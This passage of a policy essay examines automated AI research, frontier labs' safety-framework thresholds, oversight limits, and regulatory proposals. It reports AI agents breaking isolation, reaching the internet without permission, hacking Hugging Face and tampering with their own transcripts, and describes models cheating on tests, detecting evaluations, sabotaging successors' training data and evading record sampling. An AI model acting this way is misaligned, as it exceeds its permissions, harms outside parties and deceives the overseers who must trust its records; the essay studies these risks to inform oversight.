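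Straight-line progress looks doubtful after the acceleration at Anthropic. Lambert did, however, expect 2026 to feel like a huge step, with slower gains once AI had made the easy improvements. He also worries that automated research will refine existing methods without finding new ones, such as those needed for continual learning. If so, the fast learner that Cotra and Greenblatt expect could take much longer to arrive. Elsewhere in Interconnects, Lambert is more hopeful and expects longer context and more computing power to produce something that looks "indistinguishable from continual learning". He adds that this may still not lead to what many AI leaders call superintelligence.

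## Company thresholds and human oversight

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a danger, whether or not the resulting systems excel in other fields. Each has a safety framework, a published policy that pairs levels of AI capability with safeguards. Some of the levels for AI research depend on what a model can do, while others depend on whether it could replace staff or how fast AI is improving.

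### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version has been in effect since 8 July, sets a threshold that can be met through either a replacement test or a speed test. Anthropic's models would meet the replacement test if they could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The speed test requires AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in any extended period before AI contributed much to progress. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

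Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach.

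The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for automation and acceleration. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. At either level, the framework calls for tighter security against theft and a review of the case that the model is safe to use.

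| Threshold | What it tests | How a company could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability, judged by usefulness to researchers | Help grows gradually, and the comparison is with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability or speed of progress | There is no standard test for a superhuman scientist, and the speed counts only after several months |
| Anthropic, replacement test | Replacement of staff | The company never tries working without its researchers |
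| Anthropic, speed test | Speed of progress and its cause | The speed depends on the benchmarks, and AI's share is an estimate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Replacement of any research team | A model replaces one team in a trial, but nobody tries the others |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed of progress | "Substantially" has no fixed value |

A replacement threshold is the easiest for a company to cross unnoticed, because the company has no commercial reason to run the trial that would detect it. A change in speed is easier to observe, but only after a delay. If OpenAI took four months to confirm that it was moving at five times its 2024 pace, it would by then have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace.

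In July, Anthropic revised its speed test to cover cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it steady, then AI has doubled the rate relative to what would have happened. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might just be continuing. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI researchers, and would have most of the same problems overseeing them as a company that had crossed the threshold.

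### What the companies have concluded

Companies report their findings in system cards or model cards, which accompany new models. In July 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its research staff. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described that model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It continued to rate the risk from automated research as low.

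Those statements bear mainly on the replacement test. On speed, the company acknowledged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic nevertheless did not treat the threshold as met in its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to that decision but tentatively agreed that the risk from misaligned models was still low.

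METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached the twofold threshold. The policy's wording helps Cotra's case because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. Anthropic is either past its threshold or within the measurement error of it.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold, the ability to do all entry-level research work. It added that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report that month did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

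According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its levels as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, cited by Chan and colleagues, reports that the model fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. These failures count against it being a superhuman research scientist, but an assistant can be very useful without solving every problem.

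Anthropic's policy recommends that any developer that crosses the threshold make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals and that neither foreign states nor the company's own chief executive could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. It does promise to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or if its competitors all have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Crossing the threshold would also require Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report that has important redactions.

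Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a real problem, but a policy based on it constrains Anthropic least when the race is close and competitors are careless.

### Oversight as people leave the research cycle

People who do research themselves notice faults they weren't looking for, such as strange training data or a result too good to be true. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they lose chances to find problems and the expertise to fix them.

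Automation also greatly increases the amount of work to check. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second. Together they would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times the 100 million or so words that 1,000 people could read in a day working full time. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's computing power, the ratio would reach about a million to one by 2030.

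People can check a sample of the records instead of reading them all, as auditors do, but sampling finds common faults much better than rare ones. If people read one record in 10,000, they will almost certainly see a fault that appears in 50,000 records. If an agent tampers with only 100 records, they have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of them.

Companies will therefore need AI systems to search and summarise the records, and people will have to trust the summaries. Lermen expects reviewers to check less carefully after the first few summaries turn out to be accurate. One promising method is to monitor the reasoning that models write down before they act, but this reasoning does not always accurately show how they reached an answer. To improve efficiency, automated researchers might also choose model designs that do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read.

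When AI systems do AI research, faults can pass from one model to the next. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent with bad goals could plant harmful material in its successor's training data or falsify a safety experiment. An agent that grades other models could also fail to report their bad behaviour. Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way. If a grader wrongly rewards confident answers, the next model learns to sound confident and may later grade its own successor.

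An incident in 2026 showed that records of AI agents' work may not be secure. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents tests of hacking ability, which they were supposed to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. These agents were not doing AI research, but people overseeing automated researchers would rely on the same kind of record.

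Clymer and colleagues propose that companies prepare for these problems before AI automates most of their research. They define that point as when giving up AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. This threshold is easier to reach than Cotra's parity, which compares losing the AI with losing everyone.

Anthropic may already be past this threshold. If AI makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues inferred, losing AI would slow its progress by about 41 percent. By Greenblatt's formula, halving research labour would slow software progress by about 32 percent, and overall progress by less. Clymer and colleagues want developers at this point to understand every safety-relevant detail of how they train and test their systems, and to be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of compute. They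 wrote in April 2025 that most such practices take over two years to prepare, so even a company that started then would not be ready before spring 2027.

### Whether safety research can keep up

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A program can score code or mathematics, so agents can try many ideas and keep the best. On one coding benchmark, the top score rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to over 85 percent by early 2026. It is much harder to score whether a model would deceive people or resist correction. Researchers also have to decide what alignment means, including what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

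A good score on an alignment test can also mislead, because models can often detect when they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of test transcripts, while probes of its internal workings found signs that it had detected the test in 29 percent. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, agents that optimise for the test score will make the problem worse.

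GPT-5.6 Sol obtained some of its scores in METR's tests by cheating, so Lermen goes too far in suggesting that models can't fake high capability. But a company usually discovers faked capability when it tries to use a program that doesn't work. A deceptive model, by contrast, might cause no visible trouble until it was powerful enough to stop its developers from retraining or replacing it.

The main reply is that AI can do safety research too. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher improved on human work on a real alignment problem, and Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up both safety research and society's adaptation to new risks. But the weak-to-strong project had a clear score, so it supports Lermen's claim about which work is easy to automate. Some other safety problems, including parts of the study of models' internal workings, also have benchmarks, but problems without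 scores would still be harder to automate.

Suppose automation makes capability research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast. Two years would then produce as much capability progress as ten years did before, but only as much safety progress as four. A company could narrow the gap by giving safety research more agents and chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage this with prizes or computing time. The extra resources would help most with problems that need a lot of routine work, and less with finding an AI overseer that people can trust, because checking such an overseer is an unsolved alignment problem.

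### Reporting and outside assessment

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated research, how they oversee the AI systems that do it, and any incidents involving those systems. Current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what to report. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, or station auditors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules only to companies near the frontier, which would spare smaller ones the expense.

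METR's work at Anthropic is an example of what outsiders can achieve. A small team spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against showing the redacted material to a government in confidence. More access would not have removed all doubt, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

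Clymer and colleagues want companies to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. They think governments may need new legal powers to act on this information in time.

### Limits on the pace of progress

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text:

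perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one tenth, perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing at random among ten options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at research tasks without improving its prediction of text.

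These are strong objections to perplexity but not to limits in general, since companies could use a broad set of tests instead. METR's figures for Anthropic suggest, however, that companies would still argue about the result. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse this power by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that slower progress would delay benefits such as medical treatments.

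### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

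A ban would also bind competitors, at least within one country, which addresses Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. But lawmakers would have to define recursive self-improvement. If they used Ord's broad definition, they would outlaw the coding assistants that every AI company already relies on. If they banned only research without human involvement, a company could comply by having someone approve each experiment without understanding it. A group of international scientists proposed a rule with this weakness in 2024, when it called for no AI system to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear.

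Enforcement would be difficult because the research takes place inside private data centres, and companies in other countries could continue it. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification methods before any agreement exists, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

### Keeping people as research partners

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, think companies should stop trying to build AI that can do research without people and instead build AI that is good at doing research with them. Developers would create benchmarks and training data for skills such as choosing problems together, designing experiments and analysing errors, much as they already do for coding. People would help improve the AI, which would in turn improve their knowledge and research ability.

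Proponents of human-AI collaboration in AI research expect it to be both faster and safer than fully autonomous research. People and AI are currently good at different things, so together they should find important new ideas sooner. People who take part in each step can also see where the research is going and change its direction. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a goal that ignores human needs.

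The claim about safety is easier to accept than the claim about speed. A partnership is faster only while people add something, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. If AI research reaches what Cotra calls supremacy, keeping people involved will slow it down. Someone who wants to limit the pace might welcome that, but a company in a close race would be under pressure to remove the people. Those people would also do little for safety if they could no longer understand the research.

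Weston and Foerster accept that their approach, if it succeeds, would also lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself. They hope people will have more chances to shape it along the way.
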